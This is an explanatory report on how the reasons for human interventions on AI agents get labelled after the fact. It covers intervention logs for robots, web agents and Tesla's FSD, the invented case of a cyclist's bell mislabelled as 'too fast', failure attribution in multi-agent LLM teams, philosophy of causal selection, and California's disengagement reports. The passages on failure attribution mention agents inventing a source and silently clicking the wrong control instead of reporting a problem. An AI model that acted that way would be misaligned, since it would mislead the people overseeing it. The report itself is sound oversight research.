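# Labelling why a human intervened: cause labels added to intervention logs after the fact, and how reliable they are

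## What an intervention log records and what a cause label adds

A cause label is a category, such as "too fast", "wrong object" or "pedestrian ahead", that is added to an intervention record to give the reason a human stopped or corrected an AI agent. The software that runs alongside an agent usually records that a human stepped in and when, but has no field for why. The person who stepped in, a colleague who watches the recording, or a language model adds the reason afterwards. Developers then train agents on these records, count them, or use them to look for faults, so a wrong label can cause errors in any of these later uses.

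### How a human oversees a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (such as a camera image and the positions of a robot's joints) and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. Over many steps the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the agent collects more reward.

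The errors are a problem when the agent is a car on a road or a robot arm beside a person. Developers therefore often use an *overseer*, a human who watches the agent act and can stop, correct or replace it. An *intervention* is an act by which the overseer stops the agent, overrides its action or takes control.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a very simple version, in which a human oversaw an agent playing three Atari games. At every step the human saw the game state and the agent's proposed action, and let the action through if it was acceptable. If it was catastrophic, the human sent the game a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of the normal reward. In Pong, the paper defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. Two of the researchers did the overseeing for about four and a half hours,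 with the game slowed down, before a classifier trained to imitate their decisions took over.

Interventions on physical robots work in much the same way, though the controls differ. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a foot pedal to switch a robot arm and hand between running on their own and following the operator. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator steps in when the current motion is likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot cannot undo, and lets go once the robot can recover.

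In all these cases the human decides when to step in. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, contrasts this with systems in which the software requests help, for instance because the current state is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. In those systems the reason for the handover is a number that the program could log, so it is easier to recover than a human's reason.

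### What the log holds

An *intervention log* is the stored record of interventions, together with the agent's observations, its actions and any video or sound. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, give an exact account of a single entry. When their robot arm acts on its own, the software stores the state before the action, the action, the reward, a flag for whether the episode ended, and the state after. When a human overrides the arm, the entry becomes

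$$(s_t, a_p, a_w, r_t, d_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $a_p$ is the human's action and $a_w$ is the action that the policy had proposed and the human rejected. The other four symbols are the state, reward, end flag and next state, as before.

Other logs record less. Saunders and colleagues recorded the state, the proposed action and whether it was blocked. Yin and colleagues recorded the pedal's state as a 0 or a 1 at every time step. For agents that browse the web, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people over 400 tasks. Its log contains each action, whether the person or the agent took it, a timestamp and a snapshot of the page.

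None of these entries has a field for the reason for the intervention. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording separate segments for the robot acting alone, the human acting, and the robot resuming, along with what triggered the takeover and the purpose of the correction.

The gap exists partly because a pedal has only two positions, and partly because training methods work without a reason. RLIF, a method summarised in *UniIntervene++* (2026), needs only the onset of an intervention, which it turns into a negative reward. In a laboratory, experimenters can also fix the reason beforehand. If the only ground for blocking a move in Pong is that the paddle is near the bottom of the screen, a column for reasons would have the same entry in every row. The operator in the experiments of Yin and colleagues also followed a fixed rule, taking over only when the robot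 was about to leave its workspace or drop the object. That rule includes two reasons, but the pedal records a 1 for either.

An analyst can try to infer from the log why a person intervened. *Q-OIL* (2026), in which eight people supervised a simulated robot during training, compared the robot's progress just before takeovers with its progress at other times. This kind of comparison can show what tends to precede an intervention, if the log records it.

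### The cyclist's bell

In this invented example, the log does not contain the cause of an intervention. A delivery robot is approaching a kerb slightly faster than usual when its overseer, walking nearby, hears a cyclist's bell from behind the camera and presses stop. The cyclist rides past. The recording has no sound, so a reviewer watching it three weeks later notices the robot's speed and labels the cause "too fast".

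| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Time | 08:32:07 |
| Agent's observation | Forward camera image; speed 1.6 m/s; kerb 2 m ahead |
| Agent's proposed action | Continue at 1.6 m/s |
| Overseer's action | Stop |
| Video | Forward camera, no sound |
| Reason | No such field |
| Cause label, three weeks later | "Too fast" |

The reviewer was not careless, because the screen showed a slightly high speed and a robot that halts just before a kerb looks as if it was going too fast.

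The *trigger* is the event or state in the world that set off the intervention, here the bell. The *overseer's reason* is the consideration the overseer acted on at that moment, here that a cyclist might be about to cross the robot's path. The bell was also a *hidden cue*, information that the overseer acted on and that is absent from what the agent observes. A column headed "cause" could hold the trigger, the reason, or something else, such as a fault in the speed controller.

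### What the agent learns from it

Suppose a developer feeds this entry to a training algorithm like RLIF. The algorithm assigns a negative reward to the moment of the stop. It can link that reward only to the image, speed, distance to the kerb and action, because the entry records those but not the bell.

A single entry may not matter much, but a pattern across many entries will, and such a pattern can arise without bad luck. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the company raises the robot's speed limit at rush hour, when more cyclists are about, and that the agent has no clock. Out of 1,000 approaches to a kerb, 200 are fast and 800 are slow. A bell rings during 30 of the fast ones and 8 of the slow ones, and the overseer stops the robot only when a bell rings. The log will then show a stop in 15% of the fast approaches and 1% of the slow ones, and a learner with access to speed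 but not sound will treat speed as the cause of the stops. So the robot slows down. The overseer still presses stop 38 times in the next thousand approaches, because the cyclists are there at rush hour whatever the robot's speed.

This is confounding, in which a factor outside the data affects two recorded quantities and makes one look like the cause of the other. The label "too fast" makes the problem worse because a person then appears to have confirmed that speed caused the stop. A correct label, such as "bell behind the robot, not on the recording", would let the developer see that speed had nothing to do with this stop.

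The method of Yin and colleagues shows where such an error could enter a real system. They train a model to predict, from the robot's observations, whether the human will take over at the next step, and they penalise the policy for heading into states where the model predicts a takeover. They keep this prediction out of the estimate of each state's value for the task, so that "operator habits" do not distort that estimate. This is a sensible precaution against one operator's quirks, but it does not restore a missing sound. The problem should be small in their experiments, because a robot's cameras and joint sensors can mostly detect drops and workspace limits.

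A small theoretical literature covers the same difficulty in imitation learning, where an agent copies a human expert. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) points out that the usual methods assume the learner observes everything the expert used. A follow-up, *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), gives an example close to that of the cyclist, in which a human driver reacts to car horns and the learner has cameras but no microphone.

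Their toy version of the case is easy to follow. Let $F$, $B$ and $S$ describe the cars in front, behind and to the side, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is

$$H = F \oplus B \oplus S,$$

where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", so that $H$ is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The driver does whatever the horn indicates ($X = H$), which is always right, and scores 1. A learner that cannot hear but has cameras on all sides can work out $H$ from $F$, $B$ and $S$, and also scores 1. Now remove the side camera. Given only $F$ and $B$, the horn is a coin toss, because $S$ flips it half the time. Every policy then averages 0.5, and no amount of further data will help.

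Developers can learn from the cause label that the delivery robot had no way of knowing about the cyclist, although the label does not enable the robot to hear the bell. They can then fit a microphone, fit a rear camera that might show the cyclist, or exclude the entry from any data used to teach the robot about speed.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates information that only the expert observes from noise that affects the expert's actions but that nobody observes. A cause label can include the first kind, such as a bell that only the overseer heard, but not the second, because the overseer can't report an influence they never noticed.

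Overseers also act on expectations and preferences that a recording of what they saw and heard would not capture. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene as depending on what the human believes the robot will do next, since the human has to step in before seeing the robot's action. Under that model, an overseer could well stop a robot that was about to brake by itself. Guo and colleagues describe web users who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and named a brand only after the agent's choices went against their preference. Even a perfect recording of the screen before then would not have shown which brand they wanted.

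### What people do with cause labels

Interventions can be used for debugging as well as training. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) complain that developers mostly discard interventions or replay them as training data, and propose using them to locate the computation that failed. Their agent is a language model that asks needless questions, such as which draft the user means when only one fits. A rule-based program replaces the human overseer and gives each episode a verdict, a failure type and the correct action, so these are not labels on real human logs.

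In one failure examined earlier, the agent kept asking a question that the user had already answered. The cause was in the surrounding software, which had not shown the agent its own previous question. "Repeated question" would have been an accurate label for what the agent did, but anyone who took it as a diagnosis of the model would have started by trying to fix the model instead of the software.

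People who run many agents also want to count how often each cause occurs. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) describes the menu that Tesla shows drivers who take over from its driver-assistance system. The question is "Why did you intervene?" and the choices are Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical. With labels like these, a company can see whether bad routes or frightening moments account for more of its takeovers. In a tally for the delivery robot, the stop at the kerb moves from the cyclist count to the speeding count.

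Another choice is which corrections to train on. *Physical AI* distinguishes a protective withdrawal, in which the human pulls the robot away from harm, from a demonstration of how to recover and finish the task. An agent that copies both indiscriminately could learn to back off when it should continue. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, assumes that human interventions vary in quality. Sirius, a system that *No Free Checker* covers, weights each recorded intervention by how reliable the robot has been in that state before. That weight reflects the robot's record but not why the human acted, which a cause label would add. How much a wrong label harms training is a separate empirical question.

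### Who writes the label, and when

An *annotator* is anyone, human or model, who assigns cause labels. The overseer is the natural candidate. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. The software recorded when each person intervened and where they sent the robot. After each of the four scenarios, participants rated their own timing as early, late or timely and explained why they had intervened. Guo and colleagues likewise collected reasons from their web users after the task.

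The person who wrote "too fast" was an *outside reviewer*, a human annotator who is not the overseer and works from the recording. Language models can do the same job at much greater volume. In *Why2Speak* (2026), GPT-5 sorts stated reasons for intervening into five types. Those reasons come from other models' reasoning traces, and no human overseer is involved.

In *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an instructor watches through a camera and talks another person through a physical task such as making coffee, which is also quite different from stopping a robot. Several language models voted on which earlier remark, action or state had prompted each piece of spoken guidance, and human reviewers then checked every item in one dataset and about a tenth of the items in another. The annotators set aside any guidance that relied on knowledge unavailable from the shared view, the dialogue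 or the task itself.

That is a good rule, but it would not have helped with the bell, because an annotator can set a case aside only after noticing that something is missing, and at the kerb there was already a good explanation in the video.

All of these labels are added after the fact. An overseer who says "bike!" while pressing the button gives a different kind of evidence, a reason stated during the task. Saying it takes attention at a bad moment, and it is said before anyone knows how things will turn out. Tesla's menu is a borderline case. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, the prompt used to vanish after a few seconds, but since an update in late April 2026 it stays on the screen until the driver picks a reason or sends a voice note. The driver still answers after the takeover, and not necessarily right away.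 One tester quoted by Tesla North likes the newer layout because he can answer later, when he is ready.

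## What "the cause of an intervention" can mean

A reviewer who labels a stop "too fast" could mean any of four things: the robot's speed set off the stop, the robot was wrong to go that fast, the overseer pressed the button because of the speed, or the robot would have hit something at that speed. Any of these can be true while the others are false, but the reviewer often has only one column for the label.

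### Four claims in one column

The example of the cyclist's bell introduced the trigger and the overseer's reason. The *agent's error* is an action that was wrong given the information and instructions the agent had. An intervention was *necessary* if harm (here including a failed task) would have followed without it.

Trigger and necessity are both claims about what would have happened otherwise. Let $I = 1$ if the overseer steps in and $H = 1$ if harm follows. An event triggered the intervention if $I$ would have been 0 without that event. The intervention was necessary if $H$ would have been 1 with $I$ set to 0. After a successful stop, the record is $I = 1$ and $H = 0$, but it would be the same if the robot had never been in danger. So an annotator can't infer from a good outcome that the stop was needed.

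An annotator needs a standard to call something an error. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which traces failures in teams of language-model agents, provides part of one. An error begins at the step that produced a wrong output from valid inputs, and steps that worked from bad inputs inherited it. *CARE* (2026), on customer-service agents, adds that the correct action depends on the written procedure the model had when the failure occurred. By these standards, the delivery robot did nothing wrong, because it was within its rush-hour speed limit and its camera image showed no cyclist. Any fault therefore lies with whoever chose the sensors.

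An intervention shows that a human judged the robot's behaviour bad enough to interrupt, but the results in *Q-OIL* give reason to doubt that it proves the robot made an error. When participants took over, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, by a reference estimate of how much each action was worth to the task. The robot may still have made an error in the other cases, because a human can respond to a real error with a clumsy correction. Either way, developers shouldn't treat the human's action as the standard for what the agent should have done.

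For the stop at the kerb, the four meanings give four different labels:

| Meaning | Question | Label for the stop | Is "too fast" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What set off the stop? | Bicycle bell behind the robot | No |
| Agent's error | What did the robot do wrong, given what it had? | None | No |
| Overseer's reason | What consideration did the overseer act on? | A cyclist might cross the robot's path | No |
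| Necessity | Would harm have followed without the stop? | Depends on when the cyclist crossed | Possibly |

The last row needs some invented figures. At the logged moment the robot was 2 m from the kerb and moving at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the cyclist crossed its path just beyond the kerb 1.5 seconds later. Without the stop, the robot would have travelled 2.4 m and been in the cyclist's way. At a more usual 1.2 m/s it would have travelled 1.8 m and been short of the kerb, so the extra speed would have made the difference between a collision and a near miss. If the cyclist had crossed after one second instead, the robot would have been 40 cm short of the kerb even at 1.6 m/s, and the stop would have been unnecessary. The bell, the overseer's reason and the log entry are the same in both versions.

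"Too fast" could therefore be useful to a safety engineer who wants to know what would have made a collision less likely.

### The reason an overseer acts on

The overseer's reason may seem less like a cause than the other three do. Many philosophers in the 1950s held that a reason makes an action intelligible, or justifies it, without causing it. On that view, a reviewer who finds a sensible reason for stopping the robot has explained the stop.

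Donald Davidson argued against this in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He pointed out that a person can have one reason to do something but do it for another. Both reasons would justify the action equally well, so justification can't distinguish the reason the person acted on from the other. Davidson held that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the action.

Suppose the overseer noticed the robot's speed a few seconds before the bell rang, thought it a little high and did nothing about it. When she later pressed stop, she had two reasons to do so, but only the cyclist made her press it. The reviewer's label, "too fast", gives a reason she had but not the reason she stopped the robot. On Davidson's account, the label is factually wrong about the cause, even though that cause was in the overseer's head. Whether overseers can report their own reasons accurately is a separate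 question.

A trigger can also cause an intervention that the person doesn't make for a reason. If the bell had startled the overseer and her thumb had closed on the button, the bell would have caused the stop, but she would not have stopped the robot for a reason. Davidson later discussed a similar case, in which a climber is so unnerved by the thought of letting go of his companion's rope that he loosens his grip. An annotator who knows about the bell could easily label a flinch "cyclist might cross".

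### The step that would have changed the outcome

Research on failure attribution has the most exact definition of a cause in this area. Annotators label the step at which a team of language-model agents went wrong on a task it then failed, with no overseer involved. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which has 184 annotated failures from 127 such teams.

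They write a run as a sequence of states and actions, $\tau$, with $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$. Keep everything before $t$, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjust the later actions to suit. Call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0,$$

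that is, if correcting it would have turned failure into success. When a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Which step counts as decisive can depend on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues specify that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". In *HPFA* (2026), which applies a similar test to a single model's reasoning, the model instead generates the later steps afresh. Suppose a travel-booking program gets the date wrong at step 2 and the currency wrong at step 6, and either mistake ruins the booking. If all the later actions are made correct, fixing the date saves the booking, so step 2 is decisive. If the program generates the later steps itself, it may well get the currency wrong again, and the booking would still fail.

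*DeFA* (2026) adds the condition that a correct alternative must have been feasible at that step. This matters for the delivery robot because braking before the bell would have avoided the intervention, so a careless version of the test would count "did not brake" as the decisive error. Braking was physically possible, but the robot had no information that gave it a reason to brake.

Most of these tests rely on judgement alone. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model assess whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure, and notes that this matches Who&When, where experts also judged this without replaying the run. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replayed runs by editing a suspected instruction or plan, keeping everything before it, and letting the system continue. This rescued 18% of the failures from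 one set of tasks and 28% from another. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of their guesses about the faulty step and left the rest unresolved. They also found that several different repairs could each rescue the same run.

Even a successful rerun does not prove the cause, because the world may change between attempts and the second attempt may succeed because of that change (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

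Interventions are harder still, because the test starts from an observed failure and a good overseer prevents the failure. To find the decisive error behind a stop, an annotator has to imagine both the harm that would have followed and the correction that would have avoided it. Someone could run both versions in a simulator, but the situation can't be repeated on a real street.

### One agent and one step

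The experts who labelled Who&When worked from a written guideline rather than applying the formal definition directly. They were to choose the single agent directly responsible for the failure "in your mind", with some allowance for subjectivity, and then a single step taken by that agent. They were to choose an agent that made a mistake over one that only wasted steps, and the agent with the most serious mistake if several made mistakes. If no agent made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one.

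This rule differs from the formal definition, under which the cause is the earliest decisive error. Suppose one agent misreads a date at step 3, another invents a source at step 9, and the team would have succeeded if either had acted correctly. The cause is step 3 under the formal definition, but an annotator following the guideline could reasonably choose step 9 because inventing a source is worse.

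Three experts divided the logs between them and marked the labels they were unsure of. They discussed those labels until everyone was persuaded, then checked one another's work. Having a single answer let Zhang and colleagues score automated methods by whether they named the right agent and step. But the final label leaves out other mistakes that would also have been worth fixing and any problem that arose between two agents, and it doesn't allow for the possibility that there was no clear mistake.

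These omissions are common enough to matter. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When cases and judged the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In five, the agents coordinated poorly. For example, one agent told another to click on a control that did not exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 chose the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Some apparent mistakes by automated annotators may therefore be reasonable answers that the single label excluded.

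*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that drops the one-step rule. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and, for each one, wrote down what the agent should have done. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert and 16.2% by all three. The paper attributes this to experts having different ideas of a correct run. For example, one expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts a run that starts with writing code.

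That is plausible, but the numbers alone can't establish it, because experts who overlook errors or mark harmless steps would also produce many steps that only one expert marked. The written reasons are better evidence, since a reader can check whether two experts had different strategies in mind. Even so, the single earliest step is still used as the definition. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores recent models against it.

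### Necessary, optional or excluded

FLUID, the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, has separate fields for what triggered an intervention and whether it was necessary. Its interventions are remarks by human instructors to human learners, not cases of someone stopping an AI agent.

For each remark, the annotator selects the smallest set of earlier remarks, actions or states that warrants it. In one session a learner picks up a fork. The first sign of the wrong choice comes at 81.20 seconds, the fork becomes recognisable at 82.84, and at 83.35 the instructor starts telling the learner to use the knife instead. The annotator links the remark to the act of picking up the fork and labels the link "error". Because the annotators worked from recordings, such a link shows what would have justified the remark, which by Davidson's argument could differ from what moved the instructor to speak.

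The scheme then gives each remark one of three statuses. A remark is *necessary* if without it the learner would make a mistake, get stuck or lack needed information. It is *optional* if the learner would carry on correctly anyway. It is *excluded* if it is irrelevant to the task or relies on knowledge from outside the session and the task.

These definitions are counterfactual, but the annotators could not rerun a session without the remark. Fixed rules assigned 78.1% of the statuses on the first dataset, and a language model assigned 91.1% on the other. Under the rules, a remark prompted by an error is necessary unless it relied on unavailable knowledge, whether or not that learner was about to notice the fork. After a correctly finished step, the status depends on what the instructor said. An instruction usually makes the remark necessary, and praise makes it optional. This is close to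 circular, because it treats the instruction itself as evidence that the learner needed it.

How often help was necessary depended heavily on the setting. In the first dataset, the learners had seen the recipe beforehand, and a necessary remark followed 12.9% of finished steps. In the second, they relied on the instructor throughout, and the figure was 65.9%. An annotator who knew only that the learner had finished a step could not have told whether help was needed.

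The scheme would classify the stop for the cyclist as excluded, because the bell was not in the delivery robot's observations. That makes sense for FLUID, which is meant to evaluate assistants that can respond only to what they see and hear. It would be a poor choice for a safety log, because it would put a stop that prevented a collision in the same category as an instructor correcting his own wording.

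### Hard cases

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb just as the bell rings, and either event alone would have made the overseer stop the robot. If one had not happened, the overseer would still have stopped the robot because of the other. The simple test therefore implies, wrongly, that neither event was the trigger.

The same problem affects errors. Let $A$ and $B$ be two mistakes, both of which occurred, and $F$ the failure. If the failure needed both mistakes, then

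$$F = A \wedge B,$$

and correcting either one rescues the run, so there are two decisive errors. If either mistake was enough, then

$$F = A \vee B,$$

and correcting only one of them changes nothing, so there are none. The rule of taking the earliest error settles the case with two, at the price of ignoring one of them, but can't help when there are none. Zhang and colleagues avoid the difficulty only because in their definition the later actions become correct as well. For a stop with two sufficient triggers, the sensible label is both, if the codebook allows it. The overseer's reason may still be single, since the overseer may have noticed only the pedestrian.

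A precautionary stop has a trigger and a reason, but possibly no error. *MILE* gives the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The robot has not hit anything, and may not be about to. In the paper's model, a person is likely to intervene when their own action seems much better than what they expect the robot to do, after allowing for the effort of intervening.

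The counterfactual test is also a poor way to judge whether a precaution was necessary. Suppose an overseer stops the delivery robot whenever a child is playing with a ball beside its path, and that one such child in twenty would have run out in front of it. By that test, nineteen of every twenty stops were unnecessary, but stopping every time is still the right policy. For precautions, it is more useful to record the risk when the overseer acted than whether harm would have followed.

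When an overseer stops a robot because the shift has ended, the trigger is the clock, the overseer's reason is that it is time to go home, the robot has made no error and no harm is imminent. A labelling form may have no option for this. The Who&When guideline would require the annotator to name a mistake by the robot, so the annotator would have to invent one. A training method that treats every stop as a negative reward would penalise whatever the robot was doing when the shift ended. FLUID's excluded category would at least keep the stop out of the count.

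In the last case, the overseer mistakes a plastic bag blowing across the pavement for a small dog and stops the robot. "Dog in path" correctly labels the overseer's reason but not the trigger, which is the bag. The label "plastic bag" alone wouldn't explain why the overseer stopped the robot. A developer needs both labels to see that the overseer made the mistake, not the robot.

Overseers can be mistaken about the robot as well as the world. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, an experienced participant stepped in because the robot seemed inefficient, but said afterwards that with more patience they might have seen it return to the most efficient task by itself. The apparent inefficiency was still the reason they intervened, even though the intervention may have been unnecessary.

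### Whether every intervention has one cause

A form with one box for the cause makes sense if every intervention has one cause to be found. The argument for that runs as follows:

1. Every intervention has causes, since something made the overseer act.
2. One of these is *the* cause, and the others are background conditions.
3. Which one it is depends on the event, whoever is asking and for whatever purpose.
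4. A careful annotator can identify it from the record, with the overseer's testimony if necessary.

If all four premises hold, each intervention has exactly one correct label, and whenever two annotators disagree at least one of them is wrong.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The fourth is sometimes false in practice, as in the kerb case, where the recording had no sound and nobody asked the overseer. Better records would help with that problem, but not with the second and third premises, which concern what philosophers call causal selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the difference between a cause and a mere condition as a separate question from what connects causes with effects.

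The classic objection is in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), which argues that, strictly speaking, the cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together produced it, and that people pick out one of them to suit the occasion. The stop at the kerb needed the bell, an overseer within earshot, a working button, a robot in motion and a robot without a microphone. If any one of these conditions had not held, the overseer would not have stopped the robot in that way at that moment. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, reports that most philosophers since Mill have thought that only a pragmatic answer is possible, one that depends on people's interests.

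Later writers described how people choose which condition to call the cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), observed that people tend to pick whatever was abnormal, or a deliberate human act. Oxygen is normally just a condition of a fire, but in a factory that keeps oxygen out, its presence would be the cause. Germund Hesslow, in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), argued that the choice depends on what one compares the event with. If we ask why the overseer stopped the robot at this kerb and not at the previous one, the cause is that a bell rang. The robot's lack of a microphone becomes the cause if we ask why a human had to stop it when it might have stopped itself. Both explanations are correct for the same set of facts.

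Erik Hollnagel, who studies accident analysis, similarly argues that investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen influence the causes they find. His summary is that what you look for is what you find. A reviewer looking for faults in the robot's driving would quite likely arrive at "too fast".

This objection defeats the third premise as it stands, but it does not make cause labels arbitrary. Schweder argues that we can settle which factor an explanation should mention by looking at the question and its context, including what the person asking already takes for granted. If the codebook states the question, annotators lose much of their freedom to choose which factor to name. The answer to "What event set off the stop?" is "a bell", whoever the annotator is, and "too fast" is wrong. The answer to "What could we change in the robot so that it handles this itself?" is "give it a way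 to detect cyclists behind it". *CARE* works this way, since each of its candidate causes corresponds to a place where someone could make a repair, and its procedure is designed to avoid retraining a model to work around a broken tool.

Franklin-Hall goes further, proposing that a principled trade-off between how abstract an explanation is and how stable it is can settle which factors count as causes, without appeal to anyone's interests. If she is right, something like the third premise might hold. Woodward (2026) makes that look less likely. In *What Explains Causal Selection*, he argues that judgements which single out one cause are only one kind of causal judgement among many, and that no single concept lies behind them all. For labelling, it is safer to ask questions that don't require picking out one cause, such as whether the overseer would have stopped the robot without the bell.

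Stating the purpose doesn't always narrow the answer to one cause. If the question is what set off the stop, and the bell and the pedestrian were each enough to do so, both are answers. *CARE* tests causes where it can by varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately in replay. It labels a failure "multi-cause" or "unknown" when this does not isolate one cause.

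## How lists of causes are designed

Annotators usually pick cause labels from a *codebook*, a written list of causes with definitions, examples and rules for choosing between them. The list limits which causes they can find. If the delivery robot's codebook has an entry for speed but none for sounds the robot couldn't hear, even a careful reviewer will probably label the stop at the kerb as a speed problem.

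A designer can derive the categories from a model of how the system works or build them up from the cases. Many projects do some of both.

### Starting from a model of the system

A designer who works from a model of the system can begin without looking at the log. They list the system's parts, usually in the order information passes through them. A self-driving car, for example, has to perceive its surroundings, work out where it is, plan a path and control the steering and brakes. For each part, the designer considers which failures would make a human step in. They add categories for causes outside the machine, such as weather, and write a definition and an example for each category. Then they try the list on a few dozen real cases to see which don't fit.

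When a list of causes is based on a model of the system, each category can correspond to a part that some team could repair. The list can also cover failures that haven't happened yet, and companies with similar machines can share it. But the model may leave out something important. A diagram of a delivery robot's software, for example, wouldn't show that an overseer might intervene because their shift is ending. Annotators may also need information that isn't in the recording. If a robot drives at a bollard, it may have failed to detect the bollard, or detected it and planned a bad path, and these look the same on video.

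### California's disengagement reports

California probably has the largest public collection of causes for human takeovers. From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads had to report *disengagements*, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, limited these to cases where the technology failed or where safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each company's annual report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to state who or what had initiated each disengagement and describe the facts that caused it, in language a non-technical person could understand.

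So the company wrote the cause in its own words, and the rule didn't require those words to come from the driver. The descriptions varied a lot. EasyMile reported that its software had detected a collision hazard ahead and triggered an emergency stop. Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready". Uber wrote "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which covers almost anything a driver might do.

Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, combined the reports from 2014 to 2020 into a single dataset. They extracted the text from scanned documents in many formats, then removed descriptions shorter than five words and Apple's and Uber's reports, which repeated the same information. This left 14,282 reports.

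Their categories came from a model of the system. They combined three earlier frameworks, one on what makes people trust automation, one on how a self-driving car's control system is organised, and an existing taxonomy of disengagements. The result had nine categories in three groups:

- the vehicle's own system (perception, localisation and mapping, planning, control, and general system faults)
- human factors (the test driver, and other drivers and vehicles)
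- the environment and everything else (environment, and other)

Three student workers with at least three months' experience in the field marked which words in a description named a cause and which named an effect, and assigned each cause to a category. In "driver disengagement due to planning discrepancy in the determination of autonomous vehicle speed", the cause is "planning discrepancy" and the category is planning. A language model then learned to do the same.

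The paper's quality scores, which are based on how consistently the students marked words, are all above 0.9. It gives none for the nine categories, so the students may have agreed that "planning discrepancy" was the cause without agreeing equally well on which categories less obvious phrases belonged in.

The filters may matter even more than the categories. The paper prints six sample entries from the raw data, but its own rules would exclude four of them: Uber's, Apple's, and two that are only three words long. An earlier study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak started from 159,840 reports for 2014 to 2018 alone. If both teams counted reports in the same way, more than nine in ten of the reports from those years were never classified. The paper found that faults in the vehicle's system led to over three quarters of disengagements, but that share might have been quite different if Uber's "operator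 discretion" entries had been included.

Such shares can be unstable, as a comparison of the two studies shows. The figures for Boggs and colleagues come from *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025). The others are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' counts for the 9,511 disengagements in their breakdown by initiator.

| Cause | Boggs and colleagues, 2014–2018 | Zhang and colleagues, 2014–2020 |
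|---|---|---|
| Planning | 35% | 23% |
| Perception | 21% | 14% |
| Control | 7% | 25% |
| Hardware and software, or general system faults | 26% | 10% |
| Environment and other road users | 12% | 6% |
| Test driver's discomfort or caution | No share given | 16% |
| Localisation and mapping | No share given | 3% |
| Other | No share given | 2% |

Control accounts for 7% of the causes in one study and 25% in the other, although both used the same state's reports and the years overlap. Some of the difference could be real, since the later study covers two more years. The rest presumably comes from the filters and from where each team drew the line between categories. A car that drives at the wrong speed might have a planning fault or a control fault, and the label can depend on how a company words its report. Zhang and colleagues quote "planning discrepancy in the determination of speed", which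 goes under planning, and "a wrong speed control command", which sounds like control. Two companies could describe the same fault in these two ways and appear in the dataset to have different problems.

*Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* found that reported disengagements were falling even as companies drove further. But it concluded that companies couldn't be compared directly, because they collected data differently, tested in different conditions and reported inconsistently. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads and leaves out cautious takeovers will look better than one that tests downtown and reports everything, even if their cars are equally good.

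The annual reports continued until at least February 2026, when California DMV (2026) released a set covering more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. On 28 April 2026, the department adopted new rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The rules end disengagement reporting, which, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

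The department says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. If the regulator read its own rule more broadly than the text, companies probably differed in how they read it too.

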